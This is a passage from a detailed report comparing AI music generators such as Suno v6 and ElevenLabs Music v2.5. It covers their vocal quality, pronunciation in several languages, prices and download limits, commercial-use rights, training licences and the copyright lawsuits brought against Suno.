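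| v6 | 7.6% | 59.5% | 51.9–67.1% | 211 |
| v6-wild | 7.5% | 49.5% | 42.5–56.6% | 210 |

Clear words don't necessarily make singing attractive. Suno v4.5 had the lowest error rate, but the experts liked its vocals least. M-A-P's definition of good vocals combined natural tone, stable pitch and timing, intelligible pronunciation and expressive phrasing, so the results don't show which of these the experts liked in the newer versions.

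Shulman's description of v6 as more expressive than its predecessors is plausible but unproven. The v6 vocals got the highest share, but the two-point lead over v5 and v5.5 is well within the uncertainty, and the experts never compared Suno's versions directly. The words were no clearer than in v5.5. M-A-P had the software transcribe each v6 song four times and kept the best result, but doesn't mention doing this for older Suno versions, so the comparison may even favor v6. The lower score for v6-wild fits Suno's description of that model as less predictable.

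YuE2's developers include ACE Studio, a maker of singing software, so they had an interest in Suno doing badly. Their own experts still preferred Suno v6's vocals, which makes that result more credible. The test did not include v6-mini, any ElevenLabs model, Lyria or Udio.

The error rates are also lower than a user should expect from a single attempt. YuE2's rate was 8.4% under this comparison's rules, but 18.4% for unedited songs in a separate editing test, where M-A-P used the same prompts, kept every song and transcribed each one only once. Some of that difference comes from generating a song twice and keeping the clearer version, which Suno's users can also do.

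Open models have almost caught up with Suno in clarity. In M-A-P's comparison, MiniMax Music 3 had an error rate of 6.3% and ACE-Step 1.5 had 7.5%, compared with 36.4% for the first version of YuE. Listeners' preferences are less certain because developers' tests disagree, and each team's ranking favored its own model. Gong and colleagues found in a blind test that ACE-Step 1.5 ranked between Suno v4.5 and v5. *Shao* (2026), which presents another open model, reports a blind test with only ten prompts in which both Suno versions beat every open model, including ACE-Step.

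Test results for Suno v5 and v5.5 also conflict. In the July arena ranking, v5.5 was 75 points ahead of v5, which corresponds to winning 61% of comparisons. But when M-A-P's experts compared each model's vocals with YuE2's, the two Suno versions did almost equally well. One possible reason is a difference in test format that Feng and colleagues point out. The arena lets each model write its own lyrics, so v5.5 may have gained votes for better words or arrangements rather than better singing. In blind tests for the *Qwen-Music Technical Report*, professional raters preferred Alibaba's model to Suno v5 in 55.4% of votes and to v5.5 in 50.3%, which suggests a smaller improvement from v5 to v5.5 than the arena ranking did.

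### Fast rap and dense lyrics

ElevenLabs claims that Music v2 can sustain "fast rap and dense lyrical delivery". Fast lyrics are demanding because each syllable has less time, so consonants run together and a small timing error can make a word unintelligible. The vocals also have to stay on the beat. A recording can have clear words but poor rhythm, so *BARS* has listeners rate rhythmic flow separately from voice and audio quality.

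None of the results above tests this claim. Artificial Analysis calculates separate ratings by genre, including hip-hop and rap, but a model that writes its own lyrics can make the task easier by writing fewer words. A proper test would give Music v2, Suno v6 and a human rapper the same verse at several speeds, then use a speech recogniser to count the errors at each speed. The human recording would show how many of those errors come from the recogniser.

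Nishimura deliberately made the J-pop song generated with Music v2 easy in this respect, listing "crammed lyrics" and "rushed syllables" among the styles to avoid in the verse and chorus. The two lines of the verse have 21 morae, the short beats into which Japanese divides words, and last eight seconds. This is about 2.6 morae a second, much slower than ordinary speech.

### How written lyrics become sung sounds

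To sing, a model has to turn the letters of a line into speech sounds and fit those sounds to the music. The vowel takes up most of a sung note, while the consonants stay short. Stressed syllables usually belong on strong beats or long notes. A singer who stresses the wrong syllable can sound foreign or change the meaning, even when the words are clear.

Some systems receive the speech sounds, or phonemes, directly. *MPEcho* (2026) describes a model for cover songs that can use phonemes, a melody or both. In a small listening test, the version with both scored higher on all four rating scales than the versions with only one. Phonemes alone did worst, so supplying the right sounds is not enough if the model also has to infer how they fit the tune. Other models learn pronunciation from recordings paired with ordinary written lyrics, and have to infer the sounds from the spelling and context.

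Spelling is a better guide to pronunciation in some languages than in others. Spanish spelling almost always shows how to pronounce a word, including which syllable to stress. English has words such as "lead" and "tear", each with two pronunciations. Japanese characters often have several readings, and the right one depends on the word and the context. The amount of training data matters too. According to the *Qwen-Music Technical Report*, Alibaba's team adjusted the balance of languages while training Qwen-Music because its music collection contained much more in some languages than in others.

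#### Russian stress

Russian spelling is a fairly good guide to pronunciation once the reader knows which syllable to stress, but ordinary Russian text doesn't mark stress. The word замок means "castle" when the stress is on the first syllable (за́мок, *ZA-mok*) and "lock" when it is on the second (замо́к, *za-MOK*). Stress also changes the vowels, because an unstressed *o* sounds more like a weak *a*.

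Two invented lines show how this affects a song:

| Line | Meaning | Stressed syllables |
|---|---|---|
| Старый замок короля | The king's old castle | 1, 3 and 7 |
| Старый замок на ларце | The old lock on the chest | 1, 4 and 7 |

Both lines have seven syllables and begin with the same two words, but the first fits a melody with a strong beat on every second syllable, and the second fits one with a strong beat on every third. The model has to account for the end of the line before it can set the beginning correctly. If it uses the first rhythm for both, the meaning of the second line changes, and it seems to describe a castle on a chest.

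The phoneme error rate would probably miss this mistake. A speech recogniser writes замок for either word, so its transcript would match the lyrics. Chinese has a similar problem with tones, the changes in pitch that distinguish words. In its editing test, M-A-P converted Chinese transcripts into pinyin, a spelling in Latin letters, with tone marks. Those marks come from the characters the recogniser wrote, not directly from the singer's pitch. An error rate can therefore show that the words are recognisable, but a native listener has to judge whether they sound right.

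### Official language support

ElevenLabs' documentation for Music v2 and v2.5 allows lyrics in any language, but styles such as "melancholy piano ballad" must be requested in English. This doesn't guarantee equally good singing in every language. The launch post for Music v2 mentioned "meaningful improvements across a growing list of supported languages", but did not include the list or any scores for individual languages.

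Google's Lyria 3 instead writes lyrics in the language of the prompt, so a user who wants a French song should write the whole request in French. Google says the model also adapts its vocal style and pronunciation to the language. This is more convenient for someone who doesn't write English, but Google's guide doesn't list the languages that work well, and it covers Lyria 3 rather than Lyria 3.5.

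Shulman makes no claims about languages in the v6 announcement. M-A-P's results show that v6 can sing in Chinese and English, but M-A-P reports one combined error rate for the two languages, so a weakness in either could go unnoticed.

The arena ratings don't help much with other languages either. The *Qwen-Music Technical Report* describes the Artificial Analysis vocal ranking as a ranking of English songs. Suno's lead in that ranking may not carry over to Russian or Japanese, since the models may have been trained on less music in those languages.

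### What one Japanese trial can show

Nishimura's lyrics were in normal Japanese writing, which mixes kanji (characters of Chinese origin) with phonetic script. The service accepted them without an error, but Nishimura noticed that Music v2 misread some of the kanji, even though the styles for the sung sections included "natural Japanese pronunciation". Nishimura does not specify which words were wrong. One possibility is 今日 in the chorus, which means "today" when read *kyō* but can also be read *konnichi*.

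Nishimura suggests rewriting problem words in hiragana, a phonetic script that is much harder to misread. A Russian songwriter could similarly add an accent mark, as in за́мок, but replacing the ambiguous word is safer. Russian lyrics rarely contain such marks, so a model may not have learned what they mean.

One trial shows that Music v2 can misread Japanese, but not how often it does, whether v2.5 still does or whether Suno v6 does any better. A flawless song would have shown even less, because a model that makes mistakes in half its songs has an even chance of getting any one song right.

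Someone choosing a generator for Russian songs could learn more from a small test of their own. They could take ten words like замок, whose two meanings differ only in stress, write one line for each meaning and have each model sing all 20 lines several times. A Russian speaker who doesn't know which model is singing would mark the stress they hear. A model that always stresses a word the same way would get half the lines right, so only a score well above 50% would show that it uses context.

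## Prices, free plans and permitted uses

A stress test like that takes dozens of generations, and their cost depends on how the service charges. Suno, Udio and ElevenLabs' two apps sell subscriptions with a daily or monthly allowance of credits, tracks or minutes, and sometimes a separate download limit. ElevenLabs' API charges per minute of music. Stability AI's open weights have no fee, so users pay only for hardware and electricity.

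Services that charge by the minute charge as much for a failed attempt as for a good one, while subscribers pay nothing extra for failed attempts until their allowance runs out. Since September, Suno has combined a large allowance for generating songs with a small one for downloading them, so customers can no longer tell from a plan's credits how many finished files it provides.

### ElevenLabs

ElevenMusic has a free plan and a Pro plan that costs $9.99 a month, according to White. AI Musicpreneur reported in May that Pro cost $7.99 a month with yearly billing. Free users can generate five tracks a day and Pro subscribers can generate 400 a month, according to *Do I need to pay to use ElevenMusic?*, an ElevenLabs help page from June.

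The same page limited Pro subscribers to ten high-quality WAV downloads a month, but ElevenLabs raised that limit in September. With Music v2.5, Mulliner announced five lossless downloads a day for free users and 400 a month for Pro subscribers. The download limits now equal the generation limits, so users can download every track they make except those that reference another artist's song, which the app blocks.

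This gives free users less reason to pay for Pro, which adds stem separation, royalties, more storage and up to four variations per generation. A free user who generates five tracks every day already gets about 150 a month.

ElevenCreative and the API use the general ElevenLabs plan, whose credits also pay for speech and sound effects. The table's prices and API minutes come from ElevenLabs' *Flexible pricing for your needs* as of mid-November. The other limits come from the company's *Music Terms* (2026), last updated on 9 October, and appear to apply to ElevenCreative.

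| Plan | Price per month | Generation in ElevenCreative | Downloads | Minutes included in the API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | 11 minutes | None | 3 |
| Starter | $6 | 17 minutes | 30 minutes | 40 |
| Creator | $22 | 62 minutes | 250 minutes | 147 |
| Pro | $99 | 304 minutes | 500 minutes | 660 |
| Scale | $299 | 1,100 minutes | 1,500 minutes | 1,993 |
| Business | $990 | 4,800 minutes | 4,000 minutes | 6,600 |

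The API price has not changed since Music v2 came out. On the day of the release, ElevenLabs cut its music prices by up to 50% for the API and up to 40% for ElevenCreative, and The Decoder reported the new API price as $0.15 a minute. The November page still lists $0.15 before tax, with no separate price for v2.5.

API plans include one minute for every $0.15 of the plan's price, so a larger plan brings no discount. ElevenCreative costs more per minute, at about $0.35 for Creator subscribers and $0.21 for Business subscribers. The Creator rate is more than twice the API price. The higher price includes the timeline, the section editor and the rest of the interface.

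On most ElevenCreative plans, the download limits are higher than the generation limits, so they rarely matter. They would mainly affect subscribers who buy extra minutes.

It is less clear what free users can do with the API. The pricing page lists three minutes in a column headed "Free / Pay as you go", but the music terms give the Free plan no API access. The three minutes may be meant only for pay-as-you-go customers, but the terms have no column for them.

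### Suno

Suno kept its prices the same when it released v6 but changed other parts of its plans. In June, Suno's *Start making music for free* still listed v4.5-all as the free model and v5.5 as the paid one. The table shows the plans after the change. Its sources are CostBench's *All Suno Plans & Pricing*, a price comparison checked on 5 November, and Suno's announcements.

| Plan | Price per month | Models | Credits | Song downloads |
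|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | v6-mini | 50 a day | Up to 7 in total |
| Pro | $10, or $8 billed yearly | v6, v6-wild, v6-mini | 2,500 a month | 20 a month |
| Premier | $30, or $24 billed yearly | v6, v6-wild, v6-mini | 10,000 a month | 60 a month; no limit in Studio |

Suno may also have a fourth plan. Toolradar's *Suno Pricing 2026* (2026) lists a Platinum plan at $120 a month, with 15,000 song credits and 120 downloads, and gives 21 November as the date it checked Suno's pricing page. CostBench did not list the plan two weeks earlier, so Suno may have added it in between.

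Each generation uses 10 credits and produces two songs, as Suno confirmed for v6. Free users can therefore make ten songs a day and Pro subscribers about 500 a month. Max Mode and prompts with many images or videos use more credits. Unused monthly credits expire. According to Suno's *What happens if I use all of my paid credits?*, subscribers who run out get 50 credits a day for the rest of the billing period. They can also buy more. In May, Suno's App Store listing offered 500 extra credits for $4, twice the Pro plan's price per credit.

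#### The download limits

Suno announced the download limits on 10 August in *An update to our downloads policy and Terms of Service* (2026), and they took effect on 3 September. Until then, paying subscribers could download as much as they liked. The company said it wanted to stop "bad actors" from exporting music in bulk, but the limits also follow from its settlement with Warner.

Suno's *Upcoming Changes FAQ* says that a song uses one download, no matter how many times or in how many formats the user saves it, and that this includes its stems. Unused downloads don't carry over to the next month. The limits also apply to songs made before September, which hurts long-standing subscribers most. Mubert's *Suno Download Limits* (2026) calculates that someone with 400 old songs on the Pro plan would need 20 months to download them all.

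Mubert, which sells a competing generator, checked Suno's help pages in October and found that the seven free downloads are only for accounts opened before 3 September, while newer accounts get occasional trial downloads. The announcement doesn't mention this restriction. Mubert also found that Suno had not published a price for the extra downloads it promised to sell.

Premier subscribers can avoid the download limit by working in Suno Studio. Other users can't get around it by recording songs as they play, because Suno's new terms prohibit recording and stream ripping, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno limits Pro subscribers to 20 song downloads per month*. The article adds that the terms allow Suno to mark each file with the user's plan and whether the download was permitted.

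Free users now get better-rated vocals from Suno but can keep more songs with ElevenMusic. Listeners in the November vocal ranking clearly preferred Suno's v6-mini to ElevenLabs' Music v2.5. However, ElevenMusic lets a free user keep three more songs in two days than Suno allows an older free account in its lifetime.

### Google Flow Music, Udio and Stable Audio

Flow Music, which runs on Lyria 3.5, has a free plan and costs nothing extra for people with a paid Google AI subscription. The similarly named Google Flow is a video tool with its own credits. Google's help page mentions a daily allowance of 50 of these credits, but Google Flow uses them by the second of video. They therefore don't measure how many songs a Flow Music user can make.

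Udio's Standard plan costs $10 a month and its Pro plan $30, according to *Udio Pricing* (2026) by PriceMyAI, which checked the prices in June. Udio's *Credits and credit limits* lists 2,400 credits a month for Standard subscribers and 6,000 for Pro subscribers. Free users get 10 a day plus a reserve of 100 a month, and can make only three of the longer, 130-second songs a day. The page doesn't list different models for different plans. Nobody can download new songs on any plan, so subscribers pay only for more music to play on Udio's own site.

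Toolradar lists a free plan for Stable Audio and paid plans from $12 a month. These plans are for Stability AI's hosted service, and the open versions need no subscription.

### How services charge for a new section

Udio has the clearest rule on charges for editing. Inpainting or editing a song creates two new songs and uses the same number of credits as generating them from scratch, which is two for a pair of 32-second songs and four for a pair of 130-second songs. Trimming is free.

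Suno doesn't list a separate price for replacing a section. It says the older Replace Section tool makes two versions, like an ordinary generation, so a reasonable guess is 10 credits, which would be 4 cents on the Pro plan.

ElevenLabs doesn't list a price for inpainting either, and the difference could be larger there. Suppose a developer replaces a 16-second chorus in a three-minute song. If ElevenLabs charges only for new audio, the edit costs 4 cents. If it charges for the whole file, including the slices it copies unchanged, the edit costs 45 cents, as much as a new song. A developer who plans many small edits can find out which applies by making one and comparing the account balance before and after.

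It is also unclear whether each new take of a chorus in Composer counts as one of a free user's five daily tracks.

### A budget for ten songs

Ten three-minute songs cost $4.50 through ElevenLabs' API (30 minutes at $0.15 per minute) if the songwriter keeps every first attempt. If each song takes four attempts, the cost rises to $18 for 120 minutes of generated music.

Four attempts per song may be too few. CostBench collected comments from Suno users who needed from 20 to more than 100 generations to get one song they liked, and one reportedly spent $40 on a single track. These comments may not be typical, since people with bad experiences are more likely to post, but the table includes a column for 20 attempts per song. Each recording counts as one attempt, so a Suno request, which produces two recordings, counts as two.

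| Service | One attempt per song | Four attempts | Twenty attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs API | $4.50 | $18 | $90 |
| ElevenCreative | $22, or $12 over two months | $99, or $44 over two months | $299, or $198 over two months |
| ElevenMusic Free | $0 in 2 days | $0 in 8 days | $0 in 40 days |
| ElevenMusic Pro | $9.99 | $9.99 | $9.99 |
| Suno Pro | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Udio Standard, no downloads | $10 | $10 | $10 |

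The API figures are the value of the minutes used. A Starter subscriber would pay at least $6, which covers the first 40 minutes. The four-attempt budget would still come to $18 because the other 80 minutes cost $12. The ElevenCreative figures assume the songwriter buys no extra minutes.

On Suno Pro, the three budgets use about 100, 200 and 1,000 of the 2,500 monthly credits, and ten of the 20 downloads. The first budget uses 100 credits rather than 50 because each request produces two recordings of the same song, so ten different songs need ten requests. Max Mode would use more credits, but the Pro plan has plenty to spare. The Free plan also has enough credits, but it doesn't allow ten downloads.

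Udio generates at most 130 seconds at a time, so longer songs need an extra step to extend them. Generating a 130-second song and extending it past three minutes uses about eight credits per pair of recordings, or 80 to 800 credits for the three budgets. Standard subscribers have enough credits for this.

If the songs are instrumental, the songwriter could also run Stable Audio 3.0 at home. Forty attempts would take about a minute at the speed measured on a data-centre chip, and longer on an ordinary computer.

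Apart from ElevenMusic's free plan, the API is the cheapest option for someone who needs only a few songs and few attempts at each. It becomes more expensive than Suno Pro or ElevenMusic Pro at about 67 minutes of generated music, or about 22 attempts at a three-minute song. Developers whose programs generate music for customers often can't use a consumer app, so they need to estimate how many attempts will fail before setting their own prices.

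The two consumer subscriptions differ more for people who need many files. A subscriber who uses the full allowance pays 2.5 cents per downloaded song on ElevenMusic Pro and 50 cents on Suno Pro or Premier. A video maker who needs 100 tracks a month could get them from ElevenMusic for $9.99, but on Suno would need the $30 Premier plan and downloads through Studio.

### What users may do with the songs

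The cheapest plan may not permit the songwriter's intended use. The table summarises ElevenLabs' music terms, Suno's announcements and the passages of Suno's terms that Music Business Worldwide and Mubert quote.

| Product and plan | Commercial use | Required credit | Release on streaming services |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenCreative and API, Free | Unclear | Yes | No |
| ElevenCreative and API, Starter | Yes, with exceptions | No | No |
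| ElevenCreative and API, Creator to Business | Yes, with exceptions | No | Yes |
| ElevenLabs Enterprise Music | Yes | No | Yes |
| ElevenMusic, Free and Pro | Depends on the plan | Not specified | Can save to SoundCloud |
| Suno Free | No | Not specified | No |
| Suno Pro and Premier | Yes, for downloaded songs except remixes | Not specified | Yes, for the same songs |

Someone who wants to put the ten songs on Spotify needs at least ElevenLabs' Creator plan, which costs $22, even though the minutes are worth only $4.50. Suno Pro permits the same release for $10. ElevenMusic might be cheaper still, but Mulliner's promise that users have rights to their music "on every plan, including Free" comes with a note that commercial use varies by subscription. Free users should therefore read the app's terms of use before selling anything.

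ElevenLabs contradicts itself about commercial use on its Free plan. The October terms permit it if users include a credit such as "Created in collaboration with ElevenLabs", with the same exceptions as on the paid plans. But the Music v2 page listed the plan as "Personal use only" in August, and the November pricing page offers commercial licensing only on the Starter plan and above. The contradiction matters less because the terms don't let Free users download their music.

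#### Exceptions in ElevenLabs' terms

White describes music from ElevenCreative as licensed for "nearly all commercial use cases". The exceptions are film, television, radio and most commercial games, which require the full Enterprise Music plan. An agency on an ordinary plan could therefore use a jingle in an online advertisement but not on the radio.

Small game developers are exempt if their game counts as an "Indie Game", which means it has earned less than $500,000 since release and its developer or publisher earned less than $1 million from games in the last financial year. If the game exceeds these limits, the developer has 60 days to get a suitable plan or stop using the music in new copies.

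Company size matters even more, because the plans from Free to Pro are for individuals only. Scale is open to organisations with fewer than 10 employees and Business to those with fewer than 50. A podcast company with five employees therefore needs the Scale plan at $299 a month, even if it wants only an intro that would fit within the limits of the $6 plan. Companies with 50 or more employees have to negotiate an Enterprise contract.

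The terms also forbid prompts that name an artist, songwriter, song, album, publisher or record label. Customers need written permission to offer their tracks to others as a music library, for example by selling access to a thousand background tracks generated on a Business plan.

#### When the rights begin

The right to sell a Suno song used to depend on the user's plan when they made it, according to Suno's *Royalty Free Music*. Since September, it has depended on whether they download the song. Subscribers can't release, sell or license a song they haven't downloaded, and it stays on Suno. Commercial rights to a downloaded song are permanent, even if the subscriber cancels, according to the terms Mubert quotes. Remixes of other users' songs are still limited to personal use on every plan.

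It is unclear whether a free Suno user who makes a song and then subscribes gets commercial rights to it. Suno's FAQ grants those rights to "any song" that a paying subscriber downloads, which seems to include songs made earlier, but CostBench says upgrading doesn't give rights to songs from the free plan. Someone who expects to sell a song would be safer subscribing before making it.

ElevenLabs' rule is more generous to customers who upgrade, because everything already in the account gets the rights of the new plan. A Starter subscriber could therefore move to Creator and release old songs on Spotify. After a downgrade, however, each song falls under the plan that was in force when the customer created it. It is unclear whether a song made on Starter would then lose its streaming rights. Subscribing to Creator for one month to release old songs is therefore risky, although songs made during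 that month keep their rights.

In ElevenMusic, rights begin when the user creates a track, and Mulliner says that cancelling or downgrading doesn't affect them.

### Availability in Russia

These prices are in US dollars and don't show where people can buy the plans. ElevenLabs' music terms allow it to restrict the service by the customer's location or the region where it processes data. Suno's iPhone app has a Russian interface, but that doesn't mean Suno is available in Russia or accepts Russian bank cards. A songwriter in Russia should test both access and payment before building a catalogue on any of these services, particularly Suno, where anyone who loses the subscription also loses the monthly downloads.

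## Training licences and copyright lawsuits

A paid plan may let a user sell a generated song, but it doesn't settle whether someone else has a claim to it. Disputes over AI music involve three questions:

- whether the company had permission to train its model on other people's music
- whether a particular output copies a protected song
- whether the company will cover a customer's costs if a rights holder sues

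Whether a model was trained on licensed music doesn't determine whether its output copies an existing song or can legally be sold. A model trained only on licensed music can still reproduce a song from its training data, and the training licence may not permit anyone to sell the copy. It is also possible for a model trained without permission to produce a song that doesn't resemble any particular existing one.

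### The two rights in a recorded song

A recorded song usually involves two copyrights. One covers the composition (the melody and lyrics) and normally belongs to the songwriter or a music publisher. The other covers the recording and normally belongs to a record label or the artist. For example, Dolly Parton wrote "I Will Always Love You", but Whitney Houston made the best-known recording. Parton's publisher could license the composition to an AI company, but not Houston's recording. Training a music generator means copying recordings that contain compositions, so a company that relies on licences needs one for each copyright.

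Under US law, a new recording that merely imitates an old one doesn't infringe the copyright in the old recording, however similar it sounds, though it may infringe the copyright in the composition. This helps explain why the record labels' cases focus on the copying done during training.

### What ElevenLabs has licensed

ElevenLabs announced its first two major licensing partners, Merlin and Kobalt, on 5 August 2025, the day it released Music v1. Merlin negotiates digital licences for 30,000 independent labels and distributors, and Kobalt is a large independent publisher. Billboard reported that Merlin's members and Kobalt's songwriters could choose whether to take part. At first, ElevenLabs would accept only works for which Merlin members and Kobalt controlled all the recording and composition rights. That rule excluded a Kobalt writer's song if Universal owned the recording.

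Kobalt's agreement applies worldwide and lasts two years, so it will expire around August 2027 unless renewed. Participants share a pool of royalties according to how many of their works ElevenLabs used, with more weight for songs that are popular on other platforms. Kobalt also secured a "most favoured nations" clause, which entitles it to terms as good as those of any other publisher or label. This was a notable concession because publishers have often earned less than labels from the same song.

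These agreements did not cover the model that ElevenLabs released that day. A source told Billboard that the company would train a separate model, Eleven Music Pro, on the Merlin and Kobalt works and release it within weeks or months. ElevenLabs had already signed deals with Landr, a music production and distribution platform, and SourceAudio, which licenses music for video. It is unclear whether Music v2 is the Pro model under another name. The v2 announcement names only one licensor, Believe, which distributes music for independent artists and labels.

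#### The claim about Music v2

At launch, ElevenLabs described Music v2 as "trained only on licensed data and cleared for commercial use", with "no restrictions on how you deploy it", according to Pulse 2.0's *ElevenLabs Introduces Music v2 With Advanced Genre Switching, Enhanced Editing*. The Decoder also reported the claim about licensed data and added that some of the data came through Believe.

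A later version of ElevenLabs' announcement contains neither phrase. It describes the model as "built in partnership with artists, labels, and publishers", which is a weaker claim because a company can work with partners and still train on other data. ElevenLabs may have rewritten the sentence only to remove the promise of no restrictions, which its music terms contradict. Still, the stronger claim about training data dates from May 2026, and the company's current description of v2.5 doesn't repeat it.

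Outsiders can't verify either version because ElevenLabs has not published a list of the recordings. They can't check whether it cleared both rights in each one or whether the artists agreed. Listening to the output doesn't help much, since a model could learn a famous band's style from licensed music by its imitators.

Universal and Sony used the audio-fingerprinting service Audible Magic to find their recordings in Suno's training data, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Why a fight over 61,000 recordings could shape the future of AI*. They could do this check only because the lawsuit against Suno had given them access to the data.

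ElevenLabs announced its agreement with Universal and Music v2.5 a day apart, but the agreement concerns a remix platform that is still in development. ElevenLabs describes the platform as "distinct and offered separately" from its Music API and ElevenMusic. Nothing in the agreement's announcement suggests that v2.5 was trained on Universal's recordings.

### Suno from the first lawsuit to v6

Universal, Sony and Warner sued Suno in Massachusetts in June 2024. They named 560 recordings as examples, because Suno would not reveal its training data. In its answer, Suno admitted it had trained its model on "tens of millions" of recordings, which "presumably included" the labels' recordings. It argued that this was fair use, a US doctrine that allows some copying without permission. When judging fair use, courts consider, among other things, the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market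 for the original.

Warner settled with Suno in November 2025. Suno promised to launch licensed models in 2026 and retire its existing ones, but the financial terms remain secret. Suno then reached agreements with BMG on 12 August 2026 and Believe on 8 September 2026. Axios noted that Believe had blocked the distribution of Suno songs as recently as April. Songs made on Suno can now become eligible for distribution through Believe and TuneCore, its service for independent musicians.

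In August 2026, Universal and Sony added a claim about stream ripping, which means saving streamed audio as a file, to their lawsuit against Suno. They had wanted to add it since September 2025, according to Complete Music Update's *Universal and Sony file amended Suno lawsuit after judge gives all clear* (2026). They allege that Suno bypassed YouTube's protection against downloading. Suno admits that it got training audio from YouTube with a download tool called YT-DLP but denies that this was unlawful.

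How Suno got the music could affect its fair use defence. Complete Music Update's *Suno unveils upgrade developed with “music industry partners”* (2026) points to an earlier case against the AI company Anthropic, in which the judge said the defence fails for material from illegal sources. The labels also want up to $2,500 for each time Suno bypassed the protection. Suno replies that the labels were not injured, presumably because the protection belongs to YouTube.

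#### What Suno used to train v6

Music Business Worldwide's *Suno launches v6 AI music models in partnership with WMG, BMG* (2026) contains the fullest account of v6's training. Brody, Suno's product chief, said the company trained the model "entirely from scratch" on licensed music and user data, without any data from Universal or Sony. Brody said the team also drew on what it had learned from earlier models. Warner chose which of its music to provide. Music from BMG and Believe was only beginning to enter the models at launch, so Warner probably supplied most of the licensed music in the first version.

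Suno said that "user data" meant preferences, not audio that users had uploaded. It learns from which of a song's two versions the user prefers. However, its terms allow it to improve its models using what users submit and what the service generates for them.

Suno has disclosed no more than ElevenLabs about the music it trained on. Constantin pointed out that the v6 announcement doesn't identify the catalogues or the amount of music Suno used. It also doesn't explain how Suno handled Warner recordings of songs that belong to other publishers.

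#### The complaint of 18 September

Universal and Sony filed a second lawsuit against Suno, over 60,202 recordings, nine days after the launch of v6. The labels had tried to add 61,026 works to the first case, according to *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026), a summary from PayAuthors, a site that tracks copyright cases. Judge F. Dennis Saylor refused on 18 August and suggested a separate suit.

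In the new complaint, the labels also challenge v6. According to the German trade magazine MusikWoche (Schwarzkopp (2026), in *Universal Music und Sony Music klagen auch gegen neues Suno-Modell*), they allege that Suno used knowledge distillation, which means training a new model to reproduce what an older one has learned. They argue that the value of their recordings passed into the old models, then into those models' songs, and then into v6, which they call "the fruit of the same poisoned tree". They also cite a podcast interview in which Shulman said that v6 builds on the outputs, experience and user data of earlier versions.

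The labels are asking for a jury trial and an immediate end to Suno's use of their works. The maximum damages of $150,000 per recording, which apply only to wilful infringement, would total $9.03 billion, well above Suno's June valuation of $5.4 billion. At the ordinary statutory minimum of $750 per recording, the total would be about $45 million, so the damages depend heavily on how a court judges Suno's conduct.

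Suno called the accusations fundamentally wrong in fact and law. In a statement quoted in *Suno wehrt sich medial gegen neue Klage der Majors* (Schwarzkopp, 2026), it said that v6 learned from licensed content, from interactions that included the community's contributions and preference signals, and from the team's accumulated knowledge. Schwarzkopp takes this as confirmation that Suno trained v6 on the outputs of older versions, but "contributions" could mean generated songs, lyrics or something else.

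Brody's phrase "from scratch" does not rule out the labels' version, because a company can start a new model with random parameters and still train it on songs the old model produced. Suno's earlier assurance does not either, because it excluded only user-uploaded audio.

The kind of data Suno used matters a great deal. A preference signal records little more than that a user liked the first version better than the second. Millions of these choices could help a model produce music people prefer without giving it the sound of any particular recording. But training v6 on millions of complete songs from v5 could transfer much of what v5 had learned about melody, singing and production. If Suno used those songs, the labels' description of the training would be largely right, but Suno would not necessarily have infringed their copyright again. The songs might contain nothing protected from the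 original recordings, and copyright doesn't cover general knowledge of how a chorus works.

The labels also argue that Suno's deals with Warner, BMG and Believe prove that a market for training licences exists. They say unlicensed training therefore deprives them of income, which weighs against fair use. The deals may reassure Suno's customers, but they may also make its earlier conduct harder to defend.

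Suno answered the complaint on 20 October. According to PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit, over 60,202 more recordings* (2026), the company again admitted using YouTube audio and claimed fair use. It also accused the labels of misusing their copyrights to extend a monopoly over music. Ten days later, it asked the court to pause the second case until a fair use ruling in the first, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026). Motions that could bring such a ruling are due by 22 June 2027, so a decision is unlikely before the second half of that year.

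#### Other cases against Suno

The table lists the main lawsuits. GEMA, Koda and SOCAN are organisations that collect royalties for songwriters and publishers in Germany, Denmark and Canada.

| Claimant | Filed | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Universal, Sony and, until its settlement, Warner | June 2024 | Training on recordings; stream ripping added in 2026 |
| GEMA | January 2025 | Training on six songs and outputs that resembled them |
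| Koda | November 2025 | Copyright |
| Round Hill Music, a publisher | 17 August 2026 | Copyright; damages that Round Hill says could exceed $1 billion |
| Jason Isbell and three other artists | 1 September 2026 | Commercial use of names and likenesses |
| SOCAN | 2 September 2026 | Copyright |
| Universal and Sony | 18 September 2026 | 60,202 more recordings, and v6 |
| Elvis Presley's estate and rights holders | November 2026 | Copyright, voice and likeness |
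| Eminem's publisher | November 2026 | Copyright, including copied lyrics |

A licence from Warner, BMG or Believe does not settle any of these lawsuits. Several involve compositions, so Suno would still be in dispute with songwriters and publishers even if it had an agreement with every record label.

### When an output copies a song

On 31 July 2026, a Munich court issued the most important ruling so far on outputs. GEMA had given Suno the original lyrics and titles of well-known songs and a desired style, but no instructions about melody, harmony or rhythm. It argued that the results closely resembled the originals. Suno replied that the prompts were responsible for the resemblance and that its model stored only mathematical patterns, not songs.

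The court largely agreed with GEMA, according to *GEMA v. Suno* (2026), a summary by the international law firm CMS. It found that Suno's model stored protected songs, which infringed the right to reproduce them, and that Suno infringed again by giving them to users. Suno has to stop using the works without consent, pay damages and disclose information. Claims Journal's *German Court Rules AI Music Firm Suno Broke Copyright Rules* (2026) reports that Suno has to disclose its revenue from the infringement. The judgment is not yet final.

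GEMA gave the model the lyrics but not the tunes, so a close match in melody suggests that the model had memorised the tune, while matching lyrics prove little. A customer who pastes in an old song's lyrics to hear them in a new style could also get part of the old melody without intending or noticing it.

The two November lawsuits test whether Suno's filters prevent such copying. Suno generally refuses prompts that name an artist. According to Loupia (2026), in *Suno fait l’objet de deux nouvelles plaintes pour des imitations présumées*, the claimants argue that it still produces songs that imitate Presley's voice or repeat Eminem's lyrics. Law360's *Suno Accused Of 'Breathtaking' Elvis, Eminem IP Infringement* describes two separate cases in federal court in California, with the claimants seeking hundreds of millions of dollars. The Express Tribune's *Elvis Presley rights holders and Eminem’s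 publisher sue AI music generator Suno* (2026) identifies the claimant in the second case as Eminem's publisher, not the rapper himself.

Imitating a singer's voice doesn't infringe the copyright in an old recording, so Elvis Presley Enterprises relies on Tennessee's ELVIS Act as well as copyright, according to *Elvis Presley Enterprises claims Suno violated Tennessee’s ELVIS Act* (So, 2026). The Act prohibits unauthorised use of a person's voice and likeness. A training licence from a label might not settle such a claim, since someone else can own the right to the singer's voice.

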